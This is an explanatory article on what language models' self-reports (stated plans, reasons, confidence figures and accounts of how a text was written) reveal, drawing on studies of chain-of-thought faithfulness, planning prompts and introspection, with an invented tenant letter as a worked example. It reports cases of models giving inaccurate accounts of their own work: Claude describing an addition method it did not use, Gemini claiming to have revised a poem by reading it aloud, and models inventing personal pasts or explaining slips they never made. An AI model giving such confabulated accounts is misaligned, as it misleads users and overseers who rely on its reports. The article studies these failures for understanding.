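# Asking a language model to describe how it wrote a text and how confident it is: what the answers reveal and how far they can be trusted

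## What does such a prompt ask the model to do?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a written instruction, the prompt. Most prompts ask only for a text, but some also ask for a self-report, which is any statement the model writes about itself, its processing or the quality of its text. The user may ask how the model understands the request, what steps it plans, why it chose them, and how confident it is in the result. In *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhao (2023) wrote a five-step prompt of this kind for questions about the meaning of short texts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process.

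### A worked example

Suppose a tenant gives a model this prompt: "Write a short letter to my landlord, Mr Okafor, asking him to repair the kitchen tap, which has dripped for three weeks. Sign it Anna Reid. Before the letter, state how you understand my request and list the steps you plan to take. After the letter, explain why you wrote it as you did and say how confident you are in the result, from 0 to 100 percent."

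The reply below is an invention for illustration. No model produced it.

> *Understanding:* You want a polite letter that gets the tap repaired soon and keeps you on good terms with your landlord.
>
> *Plan:* State the fault and how long it has lasted. Mention the wasted water. Ask for a repair by a definite date.
>
> Dear Mr Okafor,
>
> The kitchen tap in my flat has dripped for three weeks, and the drip is getting faster. Could you please send a plumber by the end of next week? I am at home most evenings after six.
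>
> Thank you for your help.
>
> Anna Reid
>
> *Reasons:* I opened with the fault because a busy landlord pays most attention to the first line. My first draft sounded demanding, so I turned the request into a question.
>
> *Confidence:* 90%

Everything here except the letter is self-report. The plan and the reasons make up the process account, the part of a self-report that describes how the model will write the text or how it wrote it. The figure at the end is a stated confidence, which research papers usually call verbalized confidence.

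### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how each token is produced. The tokens so far, in both the prompt and the reply, determine the model's internal state. From that state the model computes a probability, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for every possible next token xₜ. A selection rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one, favoring those with higher probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the most probable token is always chosen.

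Each token therefore depends only on the tokens before it. When the model reaches the words "Could you please" in Anna's letter, the scores depend on her prompt, the stated understanding, the plan and the opening sentence. The model has not yet written the reasons or the 90 percent figure, so they cannot affect the scores.

The model generates its reasons and its confidence percentage as tokens, by the same procedure it used to write the letter. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes producing an explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". Sarkar also argues that a model's explanations cannot reflect how it produced its output, because information about that computation is not available to the model when it writes the explanation.

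That premise is open to doubt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that transformers, the current type of language model, contain attention layers, which move information between token positions. The letter's hidden states, the numbers the model computed internally at each token of the letter, could in principle influence the words of the self-report. Only experiments can show whether they do so in a way that makes the self-report accurate.

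Such statements also have a simpler source. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a language model's training data contain many human descriptions of writing and thinking, which the model can imitate as it does any other text.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Because earlier text feeds into later text, a model can use its own writing as working notes. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a task before giving its answer. Users of OpenAI's GPT-3 were trying versions of this in 2020. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists one user's tip that GPT-3 did better with an "internal monologue" in parentheses. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea systematically, using prompts with a few worked examples that each showed the steps before the answer. The models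 continued in the same style.

Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought without any such examples. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another early reasoning model, can "think out loud" at length before it answers, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

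The difference matters for Anna's reply, which contains the sentence "My first draft sounded demanding". A reasoning model may well have written a draft in its chain of thought, and a reader with access to that text could look for it. If the model went straight to the reply, the draft never existed. Comșa and Shanahan found the same problem with the elephant poem. Gemini's account ended with a revision stage in which it supposedly read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the wording. They note that a claim about adjusting the wording might make sense for a reasoning model, but the Gemini version they used was not one.

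### Before the letter and after it

Wei and colleagues directly tested whether it matters if the reasoning comes before or after the answer. They gave LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, prompts whose examples contained only an answer, reasoning followed by an answer, or an answer followed by reasoning. In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Guessing would be correct about 50 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

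| Task | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 49.0 | 99.6 | 50.2 |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 59.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 |

Reasoning written after the answer barely improved accuracy, if at all. The same was true of extra length alone. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, it scored 50.7 percent on the coin task. LaMDA is an old model and these tasks each have one right answer, so the size of the gains doesn't show how much a plan would improve a letter. The order still matters, though, because every such model chooses each word based on the words before it. Anna's plan can therefore affect her letter, but reasons written below the letter can't.

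The *request* for reasons can affect the letter, however, because it is in the prompt, which comes before the letter. Sarkar allows that a model may give a more coherent and better justified answer when the prompt also asks for an explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, treat this as a problem for research because, if asking for an explanation changes the decision, researchers are no longer studying the decision the model would have made without the request.

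A plan written before a text may also have no effect on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that although reasoning comes before the answer, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". A model's answer may already be determined before it writes the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), deleting the reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But text that a model does not need can still influence its answer. Inserting wrong reasoning had a stronger effect than deleting the reasoning, and it changed more than half of every model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms.

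An account written after the letter has a different weakness, because the model can compose a fitting account by reading the finished letter, much as a stranger could. In a small case from *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), experimenters asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, how many days there are in a week. While it was answering, they secretly replaced the word "the" in its output with "rowboat". The model then apologised for the slip and explained what it had meant to write instead. It had not made the slip, and its explanation came from the altered text.

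Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested fifteen models on a related trick. Each model picked the better of two chatbot responses and gave its reasons, and the experimenter then calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5 percent of trials. Wu then repeated the test with the reasons removed from the first answer, leaving only a label. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, and three other models became significantly easier to mislead, while six still caught nearly every false statement. The models that changed seem to have relied mostly on their written reasons to detect the false statement. All the models could still read the label, so even the six may have been consulting the text rather than drawing on knowledge of their own choices.

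A model can report a choice it never made. Shkolnikov describes a game in which the user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number. Suppose the temperature is zero until that question and above zero for the answer. Every run then reaches the question in the same state, yet one run may produce a 7 and another a 3. The difference can't come from a secret choice made earlier in each run. The model may have leaned towards some numbers all along, but it chose one only when it answered. A model can likewise produce a reason for its wording only after it has written the text.

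### What would check each part of the reply

Anna's reply makes several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

The model's stated understanding is a claim about what Anna wants, so she is the best person to check it, and she doesn't need to know how language models work to do so. If she has already phoned Mr Okafor twice and now needs a written record to show a housing tribunal, the model may have written a letter that fits its stated understanding but has still misread her.

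Anyone can check the plan against the letter, which contains two of the three steps but never mentions the wasted water. Even a full match would be weak evidence that the plan influenced the letter, because most letters about a dripping tap state the fault and ask for a repair, with or without a plan. To test for influence, one would have to change or remove the plan and see whether the letter changed too.

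The model's reasons are harder to check. Readers can see from the letter that "I opened with the fault" is true. The rest of that sentence, from "because" onwards, is a claim about what caused the opening, and readers can't confirm it from the letter. Checking it requires evidence about the model's computation, or at least an experiment that varies the supposed cause.

For a question with a known answer, 90 percent confidence means a 90 percent chance that the answer is right. The figure is harder to interpret for a letter, which has no single right version. For Anna's letter, it might be the chance that every statement is true, that she will send it unchanged, or that a grader would give it a high mark. The letter could meet one of these standards but not another. Her prompt contains nothing about the drip getting faster or her evenings at home, so those details in the letter may be false,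 but it could still earn a good mark for tone. Even when the meaning of the figure is clear, one letter cannot show whether 90 percent was right. Researchers need many replies to compare the stated confidence with the share that turn out right. Agreement between the two is called calibration.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

Research on explanations calls a model's stated reasons faithful if they name what actually caused the output, and plausible if a reader finds them convincing. Researchers can measure plausibility without examining what the model did. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that researchers usually collect human ratings or compare the model's explanation with one a person wrote.

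A model's explanation of why an answer is correct may not describe how the model produced it, even for a simple sum. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, used it to map which internal features influenced the answer, and then tested such maps by suppressing features in the real model. They found parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the total, somewhere near 92. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method, which children learn at school, explains why the answer is 95, but the model hadn't used it.

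Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its internal computations. A faithful account of its method would have sounded odd. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also warns that the demand for user-friendly products favours plausible explanations, possibly at the expense of faithful ones.

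One sum does not show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in is also an imperfect copy of the model. Still, the case shows that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation, but have reached the answer by a different process from the one it describes.

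The remark about busy landlords in Anna's reply has the same kind of appeal. It is sound advice about letters, but it may have had no part in producing this one. Tracing the cause directly would be slow. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that this takes a few hours of human work even for prompts of only tens of words. Many tests of stated reasons are therefore indirect. Researchers change something in the prompt, see whether the output changes, and then check whether the model's explanation mentions the change to the prompt.

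## Does stating an understanding and a plan first change the text?

A plan at the start of a reply becomes part of the input the model uses to write the rest. Experiments are needed to show whether the plan improves the rest of the reply, or even changes it. Early experiments mostly used short questions with one right answer, which are easy to mark. Later tests on summaries, essays and stories gave weaker results.

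### Metacognitive prompting

Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. In 2023 Wang and Zhao built a prompt around the idea, at a time when models seldom reconsidered an answer unless the user told them to. The model works through five steps in a single reply. In the version for deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the steps are:

1. Understand "the context and meaning of the target word" in each sentence.
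2. "Make a preliminary judgment" on whether the two meanings match.
3. "Critically assess your preliminary analysis", and reassess it if unsure.
4. Settle on a final answer and give the reasons for it.
5. "Evaluate your confidence (0-100%) in your analysis" and explain the figure.

Anna Reid's request for a letter about her dripping tap has most of the same parts as Wang and Zhao's prompt. The main difference is that she asks for a plan, while they ask for a provisional answer and a check on it.

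They tested the prompt on Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 600 examples from each of ten sets of language-understanding questions. The tasks included deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, finding the names of chemicals in medical text and spotting unfair terms in contracts. For comparison, they also gave the same models two simpler prompts. One was the chain-of-thought instruction "Let's think step by step". The other was plan-and-solve prompting, which begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and then tells the model to carry out its plan.

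With no worked examples in the prompt, metacognitive prompting raised average scores by 4.8 to 6.4 percent over chain of thought and by 2.8 to 4.1 percent over plan-and-solve, depending on the model. These gains are relative, so a 5 percent gain on a score of 70 is 3.5 points. The benefit was largest on legal text. Averaged over the four models, the score for spotting unfair contract terms rose from 48.8 to 55.8, while accuracy at recognising paraphrased questions rose only from 85.9 to 87.3.

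Wang and Zhao report the best result of several runs, not the average. That tends to inflate scores, and it could bias the comparison if one prompt got more attempts than another. Some of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance with 600 examples. But metacognitive prompting beat chain of thought in all 40 pairings of model and task, which would be unlikely by chance. The experiment can't show which step produced the improvement, because Wang and Zhao compared whole prompts. Every task also ended in a label or a set of labels, so the explanations were the only writing involved.

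They then examined the wrong answers and found two main kinds of error connected with the method. In overthinking (68.3 percent), the model overcomplicated an easy question and got it wrong. In overcorrection (31.7 percent), it revised an accurate first reading too far. One example of overcorrection concerns the word "easiness" in "The very easiness of the deed held her back" and "There was an easiness between them". At step two the model correctly identified the meanings as different. On reassessment it concluded that both had to do with emotional states, changed its answer to "same" and gave its confidence as 85 percent. (It gave high confidence for most of its wrong answers in the study.) In their example of overthinking, the model also dropped a correct first judgment when told to reassess it at step three, so the line between the two kinds is blurry.

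### Stating an intent before every sentence

In *SWI*, Yin, Hwang and Carenini (2025) spread the plan through the reply. Their method, Speaking with Intent, requires the model to state a purpose, starting with "To" and a verb, before each sentence. When summarising a news item about a German Shepherd that does tricks, the model wrote "To describe the specific details of the trick", described them, and then stated its next purpose. It finished with a one-sentence final summary.

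Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The table compares Speaking with Intent with a direct request and the two older prompts. The mathematics columns show the percentage of correct answers. The summary columns show ROUGE, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote.

| Prompt | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | News summaries (XSum) |
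|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79.1 | 38.2 | 23.4 | 11.9 |
| Chain of thought | 77.9 | 42.0 | 23.2 | 11.5 |
| Plan-and-solve | 72.6 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 12.2 |
| Speaking with Intent | 80.1 | 43.0 | 23.9 | 13.9 |

Plan-and-solve lowered this model's score on school mathematics by more than six points, although it had beaten chain of thought on most of Wang and Zhao's tasks. Speaking with Intent improved on the direct request in every column, and it raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 52.4 to 59.2 percent. Its advantage on summaries held across three rewordings of the prompt. It also raised the average score of a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 from 65.1 to 70.6 percent across three mathematics tests.

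It is less clear that the statements of intent were responsible. A model following this prompt writes notes on the whole article before it starts the final summary, so it has those notes to condense as well as intentions to follow. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, its replies averaged 434 tokens, compared with 166 for a direct request. Chain of thought did not improve summaries here, which suggests that just asking a model to think is not enough. But a fair test of the intents would keep the notes and remove only the stated purposes.

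Yin and colleagues also conclude that the method reduces invented content. They had GPT-4o-mini break 100 summaries from each collection into single facts and compare these with the facts in the human summaries. For CNN/DailyMail, the share of the model's facts that also appeared in the human summary rose from 26 to 34 percent, while the share of the human summary's facts that the model included fell from 76 to 56 percent. One would expect both changes if the summaries just got shorter, and Yin and colleagues note that the direct summaries were wordier. The measure also counts a true detail from the article as a fault if the human summary left it out. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that the model invented less.

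### When the plan contains the mistake

Planning did much less for longer and more complicated material. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, to summarise short stories and television transcripts averaging more than 7,500 tokens. Some versions first planned by listing the main events, others by writing questions and answers about details such as names and dates, and others by doing both.

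Neither kind of plan clearly improved the summaries. Writing the plan and summary in one pass lowered the word overlap with human summaries, from 51.5 to 39.1 for event plans, partly because a long plan sometimes left little room for the summary. Automatic measures of accuracy disagreed, so two of the researchers checked summaries of five stories by hand. They counted how many of the story's main events each summary covered, how many of the summary's claims the story supported, and how many of the plan's points appeared in the summary. The last row of the table comes from a further experiment that replaced the small model's plans with better ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

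| Version | Main events covered | Claims the story supports | Plan points in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 46.8% | 75.3% | – |
| Own event plan | 43.2% | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Replacement event plan | 74.2% | 84.6% | 87.8% |

The model followed its own plan closely but still got about a quarter of its claims wrong. The plans contained invented events about as often as summaries written without a plan, and the summaries based on them repeated those events. A model that has misunderstood a story will presumably misunderstand it in a plan too. Better plans, written by Claude, helped a good deal, but Claude had a large advantage because Grenander and colleagues had it derive them from human summaries instead of the stories. Even then, the small model would sometimes follow the plan for a while and then start inventing things. Five stories is a very small sample, and larger models may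 plan more accurately, but the result suggests that agreement between plan and text is not a sign that either is right.

### Essays and stories

Reasoning models plan before they write without any special prompt, so comparing them with models that answer directly gives a rough idea of how much planning helps. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised the score on WritingBench, a collection of varied writing tasks, from 71.2 to 71.8. It raised accuracy from 86.8 to 96.4 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 20.9 to 67.3 percent on harder competition problems. In two other pairs of models, thinking also helped much less with writing than with mathematics, with relative gains of about 1 percent or less on two writing benchmarks.

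Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the chains of thought, which they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort by type. For mathematics, the useful passages were often ones where the model checked a result or went back and tried another route. For writing, the models mostly planned the text by dividing the job into parts, and hardly ever examined a draft. After two stages of training on examples that included criticism and revision, Qwen3-8B scored 83.8 on WritingBench. The same training on other examples took it to 80.2. A good part of the improvement therefore came from training in general, and the examples with revision added a few points.

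*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In reinforcement learning for very long texts, the version that had to think first initially scored near zero, well below the version that answered directly, but overtook it during training. The automatic grader that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so they are a poor guide to what readers would prefer.

Human readers may not prefer stories written with extra thinking. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which. They chose GPT-5, a reasoning model, over GPT-4o in 60.0 percent of judgments. With a higher thinking setting, which produced about 50 percent more thinking tokens, the figure was 62.9 percent. They chose DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, over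 the related non-reasoning model V3 in 42.9 percent. All three results are compatible with no real preference, and the readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. A panel of automatic graders, which the researchers had tuned to match human ratings of earlier stories, preferred the reasoning model in 98.3 percent of pairs. It therefore matters who did the grading when assessing any claim that planning improves creative writing.

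Explicit planning instructions have a similarly mixed record. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) used them to help models hit a requested length, and they worked better for summaries than for stories. For stories, five of six models stayed closer to the target with an ordinary prompt. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), ten models filled in the missing part of a narrative, and reasoning prompts improved the results only modestly on average. With chain of thought, 64.0 percent of completions earned a high rating, compared with 54.9 percent when the prompt told the model to consider how events might have gone otherwise.

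An outline may not reliably prevent contradictions in stories of several thousand words. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared direct writing with DOME, a method that works from an outline, and scored the density of inconsistencies in stories of about 3,000 words. DOME cut the score from 1.07 to 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but raised it from 0.17 to 0.85 for Qwen3.5-Plus. Their own system, which checks each scene against a record of established facts before continuing, brought both models below 0.14. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 20 stories per model at that length, and DOME was a rival to the system they were presenting. Still, checking during the writing seems to prevent contradictions more reliably than an outline alone, which fits what Liu and colleagues found about revision.

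### How closely the text follows the plan

A plan may describe the text accurately even if it doesn't improve it. Grenander and colleagues found that short summaries reflected more than 90 percent of the points in event plans. The agreement weakens in longer texts. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model to write novels in stages. The model turns a request into a short preview of the book, expands the preview into a plan, and then writes the chapters. They rated how well each stage kept to the one before on a scale from 1 to 7 and converted the ratings to percentages, so 50 percent means a rating of 4, not that half the content survived.

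Across 240 requests for original fiction, the preview matched the request at 93.7 percent, the plan matched the preview at 54.2 percent, and the first chapter matched the plan for the whole book at 39.2 percent. The last figure may be low partly because one chapter can't carry out a whole book's plan. Comparing each chapter with its own plan avoids this problem, and that score started at 73.1 percent and fell to 50.8 percent by the last chapter tested. Zierstek and colleagues consider this too low for reliable book-length writing. A five-sentence letter gives the model far less room to depart from its plan.

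Length also matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as clicking on web pages or editing code. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plan adherence, where the actions complete the declared steps, from plan-order faithfulness, where the steps happen in the declared order. When the plan was supplied only as text, agents completed every checkable step in order in 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and the task. In one web-browsing test, DeepSeek-V4 did so for 39 percent of plans with four or five steps and 6 percent of plans with more than ten. Agents often have good reason to depart from a plan, because a web page may not contain what the plan requires. A model writing an essay gets no such new information partway through, so the percentages don't transfer to writing, but the distinction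 between completing the planned steps and completing them in order still applies.

### Editing the plan

A plan and a text can agree closely without one having influenced the other. To test for influence, an experimenter has to interfere with the plan.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) formalizes the test for chains of thought. Let q be the question, s₁ to sₙ the reasoning steps and a the answer, so that a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ). The experimenter replaces one step, sₖ, with a step s′ₖ that contradicts it, keeps the earlier steps, and has the model rewrite the later ones and reach an answer a*. If a* differs from a because of the change, the original step influenced the answer.

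For a letter, the plan corresponds to the reasoning and the letter to the answer. Two letters from the same plan will usually differ somewhat because the model picks its words partly at random, so a single pair can't show whether the plan matters. The experimenter has to choose a feature in advance and count how often it appears over many runs. Suppose the plan's last line, "Ask for a repair by a definite date", becomes "Ask permission to hire a plumber and deduct the cost from the rent". If 90 of 100 letters now include a proposal to deduct the cost, and none of 100 letters from the original plan did, the plan influences the letter. If nearly all the letters still include a request for a repair by a certain date, the original line about the date probably had little effect.

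Models pass tests of this type fairly easily. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) prescribed the structure and subtopic of each step in 1,000 short arguments. An automatic grader found the prescribed structure in 99.7 percent of steps and the prescribed subtopic in 87.8 percent. The first figure is higher partly because the method wrote the opening words of each step to fix its structure, but gave the subtopic only as an instruction. Grenander and colleagues' summaries also improved when the plan was replaced and the document and model stayed the same. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of coding agents under eight variations of the plan. The standard plan helped the agents fix more software faults, and periodic reminders reduced departures from it, but the agents did worse with a poor plan than with none.

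Passing the test shows that the plan can influence the text, but not that it is the only cause, or even that it made a difference in a given case. The request still supplies the tap, the three weeks and Mr Okafor's name, and habits from training supply the greeting and the tone. A model might follow a surprising instruction to propose a rent deduction, yet have asked for a prompt repair even without a plan. Testing whether the plan was needed would mean deleting it and seeing whether the letters changed. The plan and the letter may also share a cause, if the model had in some sense settled on an approach before writing either. The test also doesn't explain why the model wrote that particular plan.

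Failing this test is ambiguous as well, because a clumsy edit can make a plan seem to have no effect when it does. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of altering a chain of thought. Sentences that the experimenters wrote by hand or copied from another model had little effect on what the model finally did. They often fitted badly with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. Replacement sentences that the same model had produced at the same point had much larger effects. A careful tester would have the model generate many plans for Anna's letter, pick those that take a different approach, and have the model continue from them.

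### Catching a misreading

The stated understanding is useful whether or not it describes anything inside the model. If Anna needs her letter to serve as a record for a housing tribunal and reads that it "keeps you on good terms with your landlord", she can tell that it is being written for the wrong purpose.

In an example from Wang and Zhao, the clue is small. The model had to decide whether "What are the most beautiful beaches in the world?" and "What is the most beautiful beach?" are paraphrases. Its first step described both questions as asking about the most beautiful beaches in the world, which left out that the second asks for only one. The next step identified this difference, but the reassessment discounted it, and the final answer was that the questions are paraphrases. Someone who wanted a single beach could have objected to the first step.

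Anna's prompt asks for everything in one reply, so she sees the misreading and the finished letter together. She would do better to ask for the understanding and plan alone, correct them, and only then ask for the letter, so that the model writes it from text that includes her correction. Zierstek and colleagues use a similar checkpoint for novels. The first chapter comes before the detailed plans for the rest, so they can drop a bad book early.

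A model can understand a request correctly and still write a text that doesn't follow it, as their scores show. The preview reflected nearly everything in the request, but the chapter left out much of it. The check also catches only misreadings that show up in the wording. A model can repeat "a short letter asking him to repair the kitchen tap" perfectly and still assume the wrong tone. Yin and colleagues asked people whether seeing the stated intents made the model's reasoning easier to understand. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average was 2.83 for one set of news summaries and between 2.3 and 2.4 for the multiple-choice questions. These ratings are readers' impressions, and a direct test of how much the practice helps users would be to plant misreadings and count how many of them readers caught.

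## Is an account given after writing a report or a reconstruction?

A model's account of how it wrote a text is a report if it draws on what happened during the writing, and a reconstruction if it draws on the finished text and general knowledge of how people write. The two can sound the same, and a reconstruction may even be true. Anna can't tell from the wording whether the remark about busy landlords is a report or a reconstruction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* makes the broader point that we can't use conversation to distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation, the sincere telling of a plausible but made-up story.

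### Six steps to a poem

Comșa and Shanahan closely examined the account that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave in late 2024 of how it wrote its elephant poem. The poem had six lines in rhyming couplets and began "Gentle giants, grey and grand". The account had six numbered steps.

| Step | What Gemini claimed | What might correspond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Thought about elephants' main characteristics and jotted down words | Internal activity representing those characteristics, but no notes |
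| Imagery | Pictured a family of elephants on the savanna | At most, internal activity representing that scene |
| Sound | Added a line about trumpeting because the sound is distinctive | The line exists, but nothing confirms the reason |
| Theme | Felt that elephants represented wisdom and strength | A learned association between elephants and wisdom |
| Structure and rhyme | Chose a simple AABB rhyme scheme and kept the poem short | The first rhyme made later rhymes more likely |
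| Revision | Read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the wording | Nothing in this model |

Comșa and Shanahan discuss four of the steps, and their reasoning extends to sound and theme. A model that only produces text cannot read aloud. This one also couldn't have jotted down words, because everything it wrote went straight into the reply. A reasoning model could have listed words, picked a rhyme scheme and changed some lines in its chain of thought.

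The looser matches need a generous reader. "Thinking about the key characteristics" could stand for activity in the model's early layers, but Comșa and Shanahan call this reading highly charitable, since the phrase suggests intentions that the model probably lacks. The rhyme scheme has a more definite counterpart, because the first couplet made further couplets likely. (In some poems, Lindsey and colleagues found, Claude has candidate rhyme words active before it starts a line.)

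The claim about length has a simpler problem, which is that it leaves out the prompt's request for a short poem. According to Gemini's account, it kept the poem short to capture the essence of elephants concisely, but the request is a much more likely cause.

Comșa and Shanahan also print two poems from the older Gemini 1.0, and both open with the same couplet as the first poem, apart from the spelling of "grey". In one account, the model says it substituted words like "massive" for "grand". Read literally, that is false, because "grand" is still in the poem and "massive" is not. In the other, it says it considered alternatives to "gentle giants" but kept the phrase. Since the phrase opens all three poems, it was probably just a very likely way to continue the prompt.

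### Why a true statement may not be introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. An accurate report is not introspective if the model is only repeating a fact from its training data, such as that it has a temperature setting, without drawing on anything happening inside it at the time.

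The model's account of writing the elephant poem is inaccurate where it mentions reading aloud, and its vaguer claims lack a causal link to how the model wrote the poem. Comșa and Shanahan think that by far the most plausible explanation for these claims is that the model is imitating human accounts. They describe this as role play, in which the model continues in the part of a poet. They did not run an experiment that could have revealed a causal link, so this is a judgment about the most likely explanation. They leave open that models may introspect in other cases.

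Other evidence suggests that the type of text determines what a model writes about itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a chat model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, using stock phrases about being an AI language model. When the prompt asked for a diary entry written as itself, only 1 of 25 entries used any AI vocabulary. The model could write as an AI, and did so in 12 of 25 entries when the diary belonged to a fictional AI. These results come from one model and a small number of samples, but they fit the elephant poem. People wrote the diaries in the training data, as well as the poets' descriptions of their work.

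Later reasoning models still invent experiences. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) tested one with messages in which a user described a personal experience and invited the model to share a similar one. The model made up a personal past on about 40 percent of turns. An instruction not to claim a past reduced the rate from 39 to 1 percent, while an unrelated instruction did not reduce it. A similar instruction would presumably stop a model from claiming "I read the poem aloud," but it would not make the rest of the account more faithful.

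### Guessing the temperature

For their second case, Comșa and Shanahan wanted a property that humans don't have, so that the model could not just copy human descriptions of it. They chose the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The model gives every possible token a score, z, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 55 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5.

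They used those two temperatures with Gemini 1.0 Pro. A developer sets the temperature for each conversation, so the model cannot have learned the current value in training, and it has no direct access to it. When they asked only for an estimate, Gemini usually denied having a sampling temperature and sometimes misread the question as one about body temperature. When they told it that it was a language model with such a setting, it answered correctly at the low temperature and gave a rambling non-answer at the high one.

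With the prompt that worked, Gemini wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged from it whether its temperature was HIGH or LOW. At the low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At the high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

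Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence's style and the model reasoned from that style to a correct verdict. They did not measure how often the verdict is correct, and their other samples include two high-temperature sentences that Gemini judged LOW. In another sample, Gemini wrote a sentence full of typing errors, beginning "Anelephant can eathundreds of pounds", and correctly answered HIGH, even though it described the sentence as specific and understandable, which pointed to LOW.

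### Could another reader do as well?

Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report whether they have a fever, and a causal chain leads from the fever to the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged self-access, meaning that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same computation or less.

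They ran two experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, each model wrote a sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then labelled its own temperature HIGH or LOW. The prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real temperature was, because their answers were based on how creative the sentence looked. Three of them also answered HIGH more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

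The second experiment compared a model's verdict on its own sentence with the verdict of a fresh copy of the same model or one of the other three. This outside judge was given only the sentence and a description of the prompt. The models judged their own sentences no better than the other models did, and none did better than guessing.

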